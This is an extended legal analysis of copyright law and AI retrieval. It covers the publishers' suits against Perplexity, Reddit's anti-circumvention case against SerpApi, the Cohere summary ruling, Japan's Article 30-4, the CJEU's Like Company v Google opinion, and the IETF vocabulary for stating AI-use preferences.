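Retrieval is nearly all of Perplexity's product, whereas it is one feature of ChatGPT. Perplexity, which launched in 2022, calls its product an "answer engine". A user types a question and gets a short written answer with links to the web pages behind it. Publishers have sued the company in New York and Tokyo. Their cases raise some issues that matter far more for retrieval than for training: whether the user or the service makes the copy, how the service got access to the page, and when a summary infringes the article it summarises.

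The New York Post and Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, sued Perplexity in October 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused in August 2025 to dismiss their case or move it to California. Encyclopaedia Britannica and its affiliate Merriam-Webster sued in September 2025, the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune in December 2025, and CNN in May 2026. Judge Loretta Preska is hearing the Times, Tribune and CNN suits. Perplexity has asked her to dismiss the claims about its answers, and the press had reported no decision by early December 2026.

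### From the question to the answer

In its complaint, The New York Times (2025) alleges that Perplexity starts copying articles before any user asks a question. It says Perplexity uses two crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, to build a search index and to supply articles to its language models in real time. The newspapers say that Perplexity also draws on indexes that other companies built by scraping websites.

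Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) sets out the remaining steps as the newspapers describe them. These are the steps of ordinary retrieval, in which the software adds the pages it finds to the user's question before the model writes an answer. If a user asks who sold taxi medallions to balance New York's budget, this process could copy the Times's story at four points.

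| Copy | Time | What triggers it | Claim in the suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story in the search index | Before any question | A crawler, run by Perplexity or another company | Input |
| The story fetched from the newspaper's site | Just after the question | Perplexity's software, responding to the question | Input |
| The story's text beside the question in the model's input | Just before the answer | Perplexity's software | Input |
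| Any of the story's wording in the answer | With the answer | Disputed | Output |

Perplexity disputes the input claims but has not asked Judge Preska to dismiss them. Its argument that users do the copying applies only to the copy in the last row, so even if she accepts it, the publishers can still sue over the other three copies.

### The user or the service

In US law, a person directly infringes a copyright only if that person's "volitional conduct" caused the copying, a test that concerns cause more than intention. A library that owns a photocopier does not infringe merely because a visitor uses it to copy a book. Perplexity's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2026) argues against CNN's claims that the user makes any copy an answer contains, because the user writes the prompt, the software does everything else automatically and no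 Perplexity employee takes part. The company notes that nobody had made this argument to Judge Stein in the OpenAI case.

Perplexity relies on a 2008 Second Circuit decision about the cable company Cablevision, which let customers record television programmes on its servers and play them back at home. Television companies sued, and the court held that the customers made the recordings. It distinguished asking an employee to make a copy from giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically. Cablevision chose which channels customers could record, but the court thought that choice was too remote from the copying to make the company responsible.

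The comparison with Cablevision works well for the examples in CNN's complaint, several of which ask for CNN articles by name. A user who asks for a particular article and gets its text is much like a customer pressing the record button. The comparison works badly for ordinary questions, such as one of Perplexity's own examples, "How many bedrooms are in the White House?" Someone who asks that has not chosen an article and may not want one. Perplexity's software decides which pages to open and how much of each to use, whereas Cablevision's machine recorded the programme the customer had picked.

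The publishers get the clearest copies by asking for a specific article, but those requests look most like *Cablevision*.

CNN's complaint lists nearly twenty thousand works and gives examples of copying for seven. Perplexity says CNN engineered the prompts behind those examples for the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* reports Perplexity's objection that the Times and the Tribune gave no supporting facts for 3,234 of their 3,240 works. A handful of examples cannot show how often users receive copied text, but Perplexity holds the records of what its users asked, and the publishers cannot examine them until a court orders disclosure.

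The Times and the Tribune answered the volition argument on 15 May 2026. MLex's *Chicago Tribune, New York Times defend copyright claims against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes their reply that "Perplexity itself scraped, crawled, copied, and curated" the articles it uses to generate answers. Moreno (2026), in *NYT, Tribune Say Perplexity Can't Fault Users For Bot Outputs*, reports their argument that Perplexity cannot blame users for what its system does, because it built that system with copied news. Their reply is persuasive about the index, which exists whether or not anyone asks a question. It does less to show who caused a particular sentence to appear in an answer, since Cablevision had also built its own system and chosen what went into it.

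In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a company streaming broadcast television was itself performing the programmes, even though its equipment only responded to subscribers' clicks. That decision concerned public performance and relied heavily on the company's resemblance to cable television, so *Cablevision* still governs copying in New York.

If users make the copies, a publisher has to show that Perplexity is responsible for what they do. The Supreme Court made this harder in *Cox v. Sony* (2026). For contributory liability, a service must have encouraged infringement or tailored its product to infringement. Knowing that customers will infringe is no longer enough.

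The publishers point to Perplexity's slogan, "Skip the links". According to Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026), the Times treats it as an admission that the product replaces journalism. Perplexity replies that the slogan only offers to save people from reading many pages. That seems a fair reading. A tool can make visits unnecessary by reporting facts, which anyone may do, so the slogan is better evidence that publishers lose readers than that Perplexity encourages infringement.

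Together, *Cablevision* and *Cox* could leave publishers with almost nobody to sue over an answer. Publishers are unlikely to sue a user who asked for one summary, and that user would have a good fair use defence. Developers cannot attribute training copies to users in the same way, because no user is involved when a developer copies articles into a dataset.

### How the service got the page

Access can be an issue in training too, as Anthropic's downloads of pirated books showed. But a service that promises current answers must keep returning to its sources, so a barrier that keeps its crawlers out also protects pages published later.

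The discussion site Reddit has agreements that let Google show its posts in search results and let Google and OpenAI use them in AI products. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) accuses SerpApi and two other scraping companies of taking its posts from Google's results pages instead of from Reddit. Reddit says they opened almost three billion of those pages in two weeks of July 2025. To catch Perplexity, Reddit published a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl. The post's text appeared in Perplexity's results within hours, according to the lawsuit as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing 'Data Scraper' Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025).

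Reddit sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case continue. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports the outcome, and Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains the reasoning. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so Engelmayer has not found that Perplexity broke the law.

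The barrier is SearchGuard, which Google uses to try to keep automated visitors off its results pages by setting puzzles and checking how the visitor's browser behaves. The defendants argued that SearchGuard does not control access, since any person can read the same pages. The judge compared SearchGuard to a front door that recognises the residents' faces and stays shut to other visitors. Judge Stein had held in the Ziff Davis case that robots.txt does not control access. Robots.txt leaves the page open, whereas SearchGuard is meant to keep crawlers out. On these two rulings, a publisher that wants the DMCA's protection needs a working barrier as well as a notice.

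Perplexity had argued that merely buying scraped data creates no liability (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims*, 2026). The judge found it plausible that Perplexity did more than buy data, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the scraping parameters and ran the queries itself. Perplexity's argument is also in tension with its defence against CNN. If the person who gives a command to an automated system is the one who acts, then Perplexity acted when it sent its queries through SerpApi's tool. Reddit's and CNN's claims arise under different parts of copyright law, so a judge could still treat them differently.

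The ruling also lets a company sue over material it mostly does not own. Reddit's users write nearly all of its posts, but the DMCA gives a claim to "any person injured", and the judge rejected SerpApi's argument that only copyright owners may bring one. He gave weight to Reddit's deletion feature, which helps people speak frankly about subjects such as addiction and fertility. A scraper that keeps its own copy of a deleted post undermines that feature. Reddit's interest in payment and its users' interest in withdrawing their posts align here, though such interests often don't.

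Judge Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's claim that SerpApi sold tools for defeating a measure that protects copying rights, because SearchGuard blocks access but does not limit what someone does with a page afterwards. He also dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims, which he considered copyright claims in substance, but kept the conspiracy claim.

US appeals courts disagree about whether bypassing a barrier is unlawful by itself or only when it has some connection with copyright infringement. Judge Engelmayer did not have to choose between these views because he thought Reddit had alleged such a connection. If no connection is necessary, a retrieval service could be liable for the way it reached a page even if its use of that page was fair.

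A federal court in northern California had earlier dismissed Google's DMCA suit against SerpApi because Google had not described the terms of its licences. Reddit succeeded partly because it did describe its contracts, including the duty they put on partners to prevent unauthorised access.

Publishers are now also suing companies that supply search results. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that News Corp, the owner of Dow Jones, accuses the browser company Brave Software of scraping its articles and selling them to AI companies. *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (Katz, 2026) reports a similar suit by The New York Times and other newspapers, which alleges that Brave bypassed their paywalls. If these claims succeed, an answer engine could no longer avoid a publisher's barrier by buying the content from a company that had already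 bypassed it.

### When a summary infringes

In February 2025, 14 publishers, including Condé Nast, the Atlantic and the Guardian, sued Cohere, a Canadian company whose Command model writes answers and summaries from articles. Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss the claim over what the publishers call "substitutive summaries". *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), a post on the AI copyright litigation site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes Cohere's argument that Command puts "abstracted facts into new and original sentences".

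Judge McMahon refused to dismiss the publishers' copyright claim over Cohere's summaries on 13 November 2025. Tobitt (2025), in *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*, quotes her finding that the publishers had adequately alleged outputs "quantitatively and qualitatively similar" to their articles. Quantity is how much protected expression a summary takes, and quality is how important that expression is to the original. As Miller Johnson's *Déjà Sue* (2025) explains, whether a summary is similar enough to infringe is a question of fact, so it has to wait for evidence.

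A summary of the taxi story can report that New York made $855 million from medallions, because that is a fact. If the summary also follows the reporter's order of events, keeps the same chosen details and echoes the phrasing, it might begin to take what copyright protects, even if no full sentence matches. This is consistent with Judge Stein's April 2025 ruling, which allowed summaries of facts. Judge McMahon thought the examples before her might contain more than facts.

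The phrase "substitutive summaries" combines similarity with substitution, though a summary can have one without the other. A summary that copied one brilliant paragraph might infringe even if the publisher lost no readers, while a plain list of facts could draw many readers away without infringing. A publisher must first prove that the summary copied its expression, and the loss of readers then counts against a fair use defence.

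Two other parts of the Cohere decision matter for answer engines. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), the judge let the publishers argue that Cohere was liable for its users' infringement, and she allowed trademark claims over invented articles that carried the publishers' names. She ruled before *Cox* made the liability argument harder. In June 2026 the parties were still exchanging evidence, and Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* reports an order requiring the publishers to hand over their newsrooms' rules on using AI.

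### Japan's test of enjoyment

In August 2025 three of Japan's largest newspapers sued Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court. The Yomiuri Shimbun sought about ¥2.17 billion over 119,467 articles that it said Perplexity had taken between February and June, or roughly ¥18,000 an article. Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun then sued jointly, each seeking ¥2.2 billion. They accused Perplexity of storing their articles, ignoring their robots.txt files and attaching their names to incorrect answers.

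Japan has no general fair use doctrine, but Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses or to let others enjoy them. "Enjoyment" means the satisfaction a reader gets from a novel or a listener from a song. The article lists data analysis among the permitted uses. It covers commercial users and gives copyright owners no right to opt out, but it does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

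Training usually passes this test because the developer copies the text to extract statistical patterns and nobody reads it. Running a model on an article to score its answers seems to pass for the same reason. Retrieval is a harder case because a person reads the output.

A committee of Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs takes the view that Article 30-4 does not cover a use that has any purpose of enjoyment, even alongside a permitted purpose. Its *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024) guides courts but does not bind them. Under this reading, a company that copies articles into a retrieval database so that its answers can reproduce some of their creative expression has a purpose of enjoyment, and it needs permission or another exception. If the answers are not meant to reproduce that expression, Article 30-4 can still cover the database.

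By the same reasoning, a developer loses the protection if it trains a model specifically to reproduce the expression in its training data. Protection in Japan therefore depends on what the copier intends the output to contain. Training is usually protected when retrieval is not, but only because answer engines are more likely to repeat a source.

Perplexity could rely on a second exception, Article 47-5, which permits minor uses of a work alongside computer search results, such as a short snippet, and the copying needed to prepare those uses. A long paraphrase that followed an article's wording would probably exceed it. Perplexity could also argue that its answers take only facts, since Japanese law, like American law, does not protect plain news facts.

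The committee also gave some weight to robots.txt. If a site blocks crawlers for AI training, and there is reason to expect that its owner will sell the material as a database for analysis, copying it anyway may cause the unreasonable harm that Article 30-4 forbids. Blocking crawlers can therefore help a Japanese owner if there is a market to protect, even though it counts for little under the DMCA.

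### Whether retrieval deserves lighter duties

Retrieval arguably takes less from a publisher than training does. The service reads the page to answer one person's question and names the source, and nothing from the article stays in the model's weights. A publisher that changes its mind can have the page removed from the index. A person could ask a research assistant to read the same page and report back, and nobody would expect the assistant to buy a licence.

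The publishers dispute each part of this account. Britannica (2025) alleges that Perplexity takes as much content as it can and often returns it word for word or nearly so. Perplexity can also use an indexed page to answer any number of people. The links help only if readers follow them, and Perplexity advertises that they don't need to. Credit can even do harm, since CNN complains, as Cohere's opponents do, of false information appearing under its name. A publisher that loses visitors to Perplexity's answers loses them whether or not the model's weights retain its articles.

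Perplexity resembles a research assistant when a user gives it a link and asks about that page, provided the user could have opened the page and Perplexity discards it afterwards. The comparison fits poorly with an index of billions of pages that Perplexity copied before anyone asked. CNN's history with Perplexity suggests that publishers can sell this use. In 2025 the two companies negotiated terms for CNN to join Comet Plus, Perplexity's paid bundle of news sources, starting 1 October. They later ended the agreement, and CNN sued in May 2026.

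## Like Company v Google: training and retrieval under EU copyright law

American judges decide AI copyright cases under fair use, a general test that Congress wrote decades before chatbots existed. The European Union's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market has more specific rules. Article 4 contains the text and data mining exception, and Article 15 gives news publishers a right over the "online use" of their publications by internet services. A Hungarian dispute, *Like Company v Google*, has brought both articles before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, in its first case about generative AI.

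### The dolphin article

Like Company runs several free Hungarian websites and earns advertising revenue in proportion to the number of visitors. On 21 July 2023 one of these sites, balatonkornyeke.hu, reported that the singer Kozsó still hoped, after more than 20 years, to put freshwater dolphins in an aquarium beside Lake Balaton.

Someone later asked Google's chatbot Gemini, originally called Bard, to summarise the site's article about the plan. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the reply described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. The reply also mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. The invented figures are inconsistent, since a pool of that size could hold 1,875 cubic metres.

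Like Company sued Google in a Budapest court. It says Google trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in answers between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. It relies only on Article 15, not on copyright in the articles. Article 15 gives publishers established in the EU a right separate from the journalist's copyright. The right doesn't cover links or "very short extracts". It lasts two years, counted from the 1 January after publication, so it protected Like Company's article about dolphins until the end of 2025. It therefore covers the recent news that people ask chatbots about, but little of a publisher's archive.

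According to the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), Google argued that the reply repeated only some facts from the article and that Gemini had made up most of the rest. Google also argued that any copying would count as a very short extract or fall under the exceptions for temporary copies or for text and data mining. It added that the answers reached no new public, because every internet user could already read the articles.

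The Hungarian court paused the case and sent the CJEU four questions. Two ask whether training reproduces a publisher's articles and, if so, whether Article 4 allows it. The other two concern the chatbot's answers: whether displaying text from an article communicates it to the public, and whether the provider reproduces the article when the user's prompt referred to it.

The CJEU interprets EU law, and the Hungarian court then applies that interpretation to decide the case. Other national courts must follow the interpretation in similar cases. In cases that raise new questions, one of the Court's Advocates General first publishes an independent opinion proposing an answer. The opinion does not bind the judges, but they usually follow such opinions, according to AFP's *IA* (2026).

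Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026, and AFP expected a judgment within about six months. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* listed the case as under deliberation in late November, and the Court had not ruled by early December.

### Training

Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the two questions about training. According to the CJEU's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), his reasons are that nothing shows Google used Like Company's articles to train Gemini, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so Article 15 would not cover it in any case.

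If the second reason is accepted, every news publisher in the EU could object to training only through copyright, which it may or may not have acquired from its journalists. The directive gives some ground for doubting that reason. Article 4 applies the mining exception to the Article 15 right, so the legislators seem to have thought that some mining could be an online use, though this does not prove that training is one.

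*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses training anyway to help the Court, though Szpunar warns that some of his views on it are provisional. He considers the stages before training, training itself and the finished model, and concludes that training involves reproduction. A developer therefore needs either permission or an exception.

Szpunar finds the exception in Article 4. The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" that analyses digital text and data to generate information, including "patterns, trends and correlations". Training software analyses text to find patterns, but it is unclear whether the legislators who wrote this in 2019 meant to include systems that use the patterns to write new text. He considers the wording, context and purpose of the article and concludes that, as a rule, the exception covers training.

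The exception must also pass a three-step test that applies throughout EU copyright law. It must concern a special case, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Szpunar thinks training passes all three.

The middle step, whether the exception conflicts with normal exploitation, is the hardest. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points out that the opinion accepts that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. A rule that lets developers take for free what owners already sell seems to conflict with normal exploitation. The best answer is that Article 4 lets owners opt out, so an owner who wants to sell training licences can refuse free mining and then negotiate. In the United States, by contrast, an owner's objection does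 not make a fair use unfair.

Google's spokesperson told AFP that Szpunar recognises that EU law allows training on publicly accessible information. That is a fair account of his opinion, but if the judges accept his advice that the training questions are inadmissible, the court will not rule on training in this case.

### How the opt-out works

Article 4 applies only if the developer has lawful access to the work and the owner has not "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner. For online material, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate manner.

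KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that, as Szpunar applies these conditions, a developer lacks lawful access if it collects works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or gets around technical protection. In the United States, Judge Alsup similarly refused to excuse Anthropic's pirated library.

Szpunar accepts an opt-out in robots.txt, including one that uses Google-Extended, a name a site can list in that file to refuse the use of its pages for Gemini. A sentence in a site's terms of use may also be enough, if current crawlers can reliably understand it. The standard therefore changes with the technology, since a language model can easily read a refusal in ordinary Hungarian that a crawler built in 2019 would have missed.

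If the publisher of the dolphin article adds a refusal to its robots.txt file, the exception no longer covers copying the article for training, and a developer needs a licence to do so. If the publisher does nothing, the developer may copy the article without paying. EU legislators chose to treat a publisher's silence as permission for mining, while OpenAI wants a US judge to treat it as permission for retrieval.

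The opt-out does not protect owners completely. Google introduced Google-Extended only in September 2023, more than three months into the period Like Company complains about. Copyright is also territorial, so a developer that makes all its training copies outside the EU may argue that Article 4 never applied to those copies. Google told the Hungarian court that it had not trained Gemini in Hungary. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by separately requiring model providers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs.

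An owner also has trouble finding out whether a developer complied. Szpunar points to the training data summaries that the AI Act requires providers of large models to publish. These may help a national newspaper, but they are much less likely to name a local site about Lake Balaton.

Owners cannot opt out of Article 3 of the directive, which lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research. The discussion of benchmark licences addresses whether Article 4 also covers copying a work to test a model.

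### Retrieval

Szpunar treats the two questions about chatbot answers as the real subject of the case. He presumes that Gemini used Like Company's articles to answer users. The dolphin reply is weak evidence of that, because the user's prompt had already named the website, the singer, the dolphins and the lake, and Gemini invented most of the detail. It could have written the reply without opening the article. The Hungarian court will have to decide whether Gemini used the articles.

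In his view, retrieval is an online use because the chatbot fetches an article from the publisher's site and reuses it to answer a user. He also sees no territorial obstacle to applying Article 15 to retrieval. On this reading, the publisher's right covers Gemini's answers but not its training.

An online use can still be lawful. According to the CJEU, Szpunar thinks Article 15 protects a publisher's investment in producing articles without giving it a monopoly on the news. The right covers how a story is written and, as in American law, leaves the facts free to use. On this basis, he identifies two ways retrieval can infringe.

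Retrieval can involve technical copies of an article, and Szpunar thinks the circumstances determine whether those copies matter legally. They matter if the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully by getting around an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall or a block on scraping. Otherwise the chatbot may fetch an open page and read it. This is much better for developers than the rule publishers want in New York, where they argue that each fetched copy needs permission or a defence.

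A robots.txt refusal is a harder case than a paywall because it can be a valid opt-out from mining without being an "effective" barrier. Judge Stein did not accept robots.txt as a digital lock. If the Court reads "effective" strictly, a publisher would need a working block to control retrieval, as Reddit did against SerpApi.

A chatbot's answer also infringes if readers can recognise the article's form of expression in it to such an extent that they no longer need the original. If this happens systematically when users ask about an article, the chatbot makes the article available to the public, which is a separate infringement.

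The provider is liable if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to prevent them credibly and effectively. This rule would greatly weaken Perplexity's argument that the user makes the copy. An answer engine that sells retellings of the news could be liable because of its business model. For a general chatbot such as Gemini, the safeguards would probably matter more, and Szpunar thinks Google seems to have suitable ones. KIberblick notes that he does not specify which safeguards are required. It suggests instructions against quoting, limits on the length of borrowed passages and a comparison of each answer with its source.

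Google also argued that a publisher that leaves its articles open implicitly agrees to their use in chatbots. Szpunar rejects this because Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may harm its place in search results. Leaving a page open may show only that the publisher wants people to find it.

He then gives the Hungarian court guidance on its case, and according to Rijo, he thinks the dolphin reply probably does not infringe. The details Gemini made up help Google's case because they did not come from the article. A more accurate summary would have carried more legal risk if it had followed the article's wording closely.

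### Two answers about one article

Imagine that a news site publishes this short item, which is invented for the example:

> For twenty years the singer has imagined two grey dolphins surfacing off a packed shoreline on a summer evening, in a lake that has never held one. He has taken his plan to the council three times, and each time the councillors thanked him warmly and moved on to discuss parking.

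A user asks a chatbot what is happening with the dolphins, and it replies:

> A singer wants to bring dolphins to the lake and has had the idea for 20 years. He has presented the plan to the council three times, but it has not taken the idea up.

This answer should be lawful if the page was open to everyone. It reports who wants what, for how long and with what result, and it leaves out the writer's picture of the lake and the joke about parking. Another chatbot replies:

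> For two decades the singer has pictured the same summer evening, with a crowded shore and two grey backs breaking the surface of water where no dolphin has ever swum. The council has heard him three times, and each time it thanked him warmly and moved on to the parking.

This answer probably infringes. It changes nearly every word but keeps the scene, the order and the joke, and it gives readers little reason to open the original. Rijo notes that paraphrasing does not make an answer safe under Szpunar's test.

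A filter that looks only for matching words would flag the wrong reply. The lawful reply shares six consecutive words with the article ("plan to the council three times"), while the infringing one never shares more than three. Telling them apart requires judging how much of the article's writing survives the rewording, and judges could disagree about that.

Length also matters. If the item were the opening of a long feature, the second answer would still be recognisable, but the reader would need the original for the rest. It might then be lawful, though a chatbot that retold the whole feature in the same way would infringe. The route to the page can change the result too:

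| Answer | The page was open | The chatbot bypassed a paywall |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only the facts | Lawful | Infringes, because of how the chatbot got the page |
| Retells the item closely | Infringes, because of the answer | Infringes on both grounds |

Even a lawful chatbot answer may deprive a publisher such as Like Company of a visitor and the resulting advertising income. Under Szpunar's test, that loss counts only if the answer also reproduces the article's expression.

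### Can publishers bargain?

Szpunar thinks his test balances the two sides fairly. Publishers can block scraping and sue over close copies, and chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. He concludes that publishers have "a strong bargaining position".

Schrepel, who studies competition law, disputes this. He counted 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. He argues that a party bargains well when it can do without a deal, and that Szpunar never asks what happens to each side if the talks fail. The opinion does note that blocking Google's bots may affect a site's place in search. A publisher that refuses Google could therefore lose readers from its search engine, while Google can get the same news from another publisher.

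The history of Article 15 supports Schrepel. *The Media Pluralism Paradox* recounts that when France introduced the right, Google avoided it by showing article previews only where publishers opted in, and negotiated only after competition measures forced it to. Under earlier national laws, Google required free licences in Germany and shut Google News in Spain. In a 2026 judgment about Meta, the CJEU confirmed that EU law creates no general duty to pay publishers. As *Rebalancing imbalances in the Digital Economy* explains, a state cannot make a platform pay publishers if the platform neither uses their articles nor intends to.

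But Schrepel's argument is strongest against Google, which runs both the search engine and the chatbot. A publisher can block OpenAI's search crawler and keep its place in Google's results. Even at Google, Google-Extended weakens the link between search and the chatbot, because Google says a site can use it to opt out without affecting its position in search. An exclusive story also gives a publisher some bargaining power, but only until another outlet reports the same facts.

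Szpunar's test would also hold up against the criticism, because he leaves facts free based on the purpose of Article 15, and that reasoning does not depend on bargaining power. The criticism does undermine his assurance that the result is fair to publishers. A broader right might not help them much, because Google could respond by dropping their articles, as it threatened to do with previews.

Schrepel looks to competition law instead. Five competition authorities have examined dealings between Google and publishers since 2020, and the European Commission opened an investigation into the same conduct eleven months before the opinion. The opinion cites none of this. ICLE, a US think tank, argues in a white paper that competition law is a poor way to compensate publishers for lost traffic. It sees little basis for competition action when Google offers summaries through a standalone service,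 and thinks copyright and licensing are the main issue there. The Gemini chatbot fits that description fairly well. The concern about shared bots is different because it depends on Google's power in search, which competition law is better suited to address.

### Input and output

Copyright lawyers usually analyse what goes into a model separately from what comes out. At the Court's hearing in March 2026, Szpunar asked a line of questions that Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, called "particularly problematic". Guadamuz feared that the separation might not survive the case.

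The opinion should be reassuring about training. Szpunar deals with training and answers in separate parts of the opinion, under different articles, and does not suggest that one bad answer would make the training unlawful. This resembles the US government's position that judges should assess each use separately.

Szpunar does connect input and output in retrieval, since an unlawful fetch can make the use infringing even if the answer contains only facts. This seems reasonable because a court can match a particular fetch to a particular answer, but it can seldom trace an answer to particular training data.

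Guadamuz also wrote a longer study of the case with Enrico Bonadio, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), which discloses funding from Google. They argue that training is not in itself reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns instead of fixing protected expression. Szpunar disagrees, although he also thinks that training is usually lawful.

The disagreement affects whether an owner's opt-out has legal force. If training copies nothing, the developer does not need the Article 4 exception, and an owner's refusal under that article does not bind the developer. On Szpunar's view, it does. His argument is stronger, at least for the stages before training, because the files in a developer's dataset are copies whatever the weights later contain. Bonadio and Guadamuz themselves say that more evidence about the technical steps would be valuable.

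On retrieval, they conclude that summaries which paraphrase an article within "very short extracts" fall outside Article 15. Szpunar would allow many of the same summaries, but his limit depends on whether the answer borrows the article's way of telling the story and replaces the article for the reader, rather than on length. The second chatbot's answer about the dolphins is only a few sentences long, but so is the item it retells.

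### How much should the Court decide?

The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, urged the Court to be cautious because the Hungarian reference is "factually murky" and the consequences could be far-reaching. It also warned that if the Court describes a fast-moving technology ambiguously, Europe may miss some of the benefits of AI.

The reference has problems. The CJEU's summary of it describes Gemini's training as "string searching", which finds exact matches in text and is not how a language model learns. The summary states that Gemini is not an information retrieval system, but then that it collects data from Google Search. It also gives a different end date for the infringement, 7 February 2024. The main example in the reference is an answer that was mostly false.

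Hong reports for Courthouse News that a judge at the hearing asked Google whether language models risk reproducing existing text. Google's lawyer replied that nobody could rule it out completely, but that the model builds text probabilistically and does not retrieve stored passages. That answer concerns what the model learned in training and left the question of retrieval largely open.

Szpunar advises the Court to leave training for another case, which is the kind of caution the Society wanted. He also answers the first and fourth questions together, as the Society suggested. On retrieval he proposes a complete test, but the only chatbot answer he can apply it to probably passes. If the Court adopts the test, national judges will know they must look for recognisable expression, but they will have no example from the Court of a chatbot answer that takes too much.

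Waiting for a clearer case would also prolong the uncertainty for developers and publishers. The Hungarian court made this reference in March 2025, and AFP estimates that the answer will come in spring 2027. If a new reference about training took as long, they would be relying on a provisional opinion until about 2029.

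## The IETF vocabulary for stating which AI uses a publisher allows

EU law lets a publisher refuse text and data mining, but the refusal has to be in a form that a crawler can read. Most publishers use robots.txt, which only lets them list the paths that a named crawler may or may not open. Publishers cannot use it to say that a crawler may open a page and show it in search results but must keep it out of training data. Google explained in October 2026 that the standard covers crawling and not what happens to the content afterwards (Southern, 2026, *Google's Illyes*).

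The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published the current standard for robots.txt in 2022. In early 2025 it set up a working group, AI Preferences, to develop what robots.txt lacks, a standard way for publishers to state which AI uses they allow. The group has adopted two drafts, a vocabulary of uses and a method of attaching preferences to pages. Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future and Martin Thomson of the browser maker Mozilla write the vocabulary. The latest version, Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, is from September 2026 and carries a warning that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus.

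### What a crawler does with the line

Suppose the Times wants the taxi story to appear in search results but not in training data. Under the two drafts, its robots.txt file could read:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

The first two lines let every crawler open every page. The third, which is new, states the publisher's preference. A server can also send the same preference with each page in the HTTP header, which contains technical information that browsers receive but don't display. The IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) gives examples of both.

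A company that follows the drafts looks for three labels: `train-ai`, `ai-use` and `search`. `y` means the publisher allows the use, and `n` means it does not. Anything else, including a missing label, leaves the preference unknown. Under the Times's line, the company may fetch the taxi story and list it in search results, but should not train a generative model on it. The line states no preference on whether a chatbot may retrieve the story to answer a question about medallions. The Times would have to add `ai-use=n` to disallow that.

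The syntax is unforgiving, and a publisher that makes a mistake gets no error message:

| Line | Training | AI use | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| `train-ai=n, search=y` | Disallowed | Unknown | Allowed |
| `train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y` | Disallowed | Disallowed | Allowed |
| `train-ai=no, search=yes` | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| `Train-AI=n, search=y` | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` | Allowed | Unknown | Unknown |

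The capital letters in the fourth line make the whole line unreadable, so the search preference is lost too. In the last line, only the final value counts.

Keller and Thomson take no position on what a company should do when a preference is unknown, which leaves the question to the law. In the EU, companies may mine data if the publisher has stated no preference. If a company finds conflicting preferences, for instance `y` in robots.txt and `n` in the header, the refusal takes precedence. A contract normally overrides both preferences, so a developer that had bought a training licence from the Times could ignore the `n`.

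Under the September draft, `search=y` also lets a search engine train models on the taxi story, provided it uses those models only for search, even if the same line contains `train-ai=n`. The drafters arrived at this rule after a long argument about whether search and AI can be separated at all.

### How the categories changed

The June 2025 version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) had five categories. The broadest was text and data mining, defined much as in the EU directive. It included the other four, which were AI training, generative AI training, search and AI inference. A preference for a broad category applied to the narrower ones within it unless the publisher stated otherwise, so `tdm=n, search=y` would have refused everything except search. AI inference meant using a page "as input to a trained AI/ML model", which covers retrieval.

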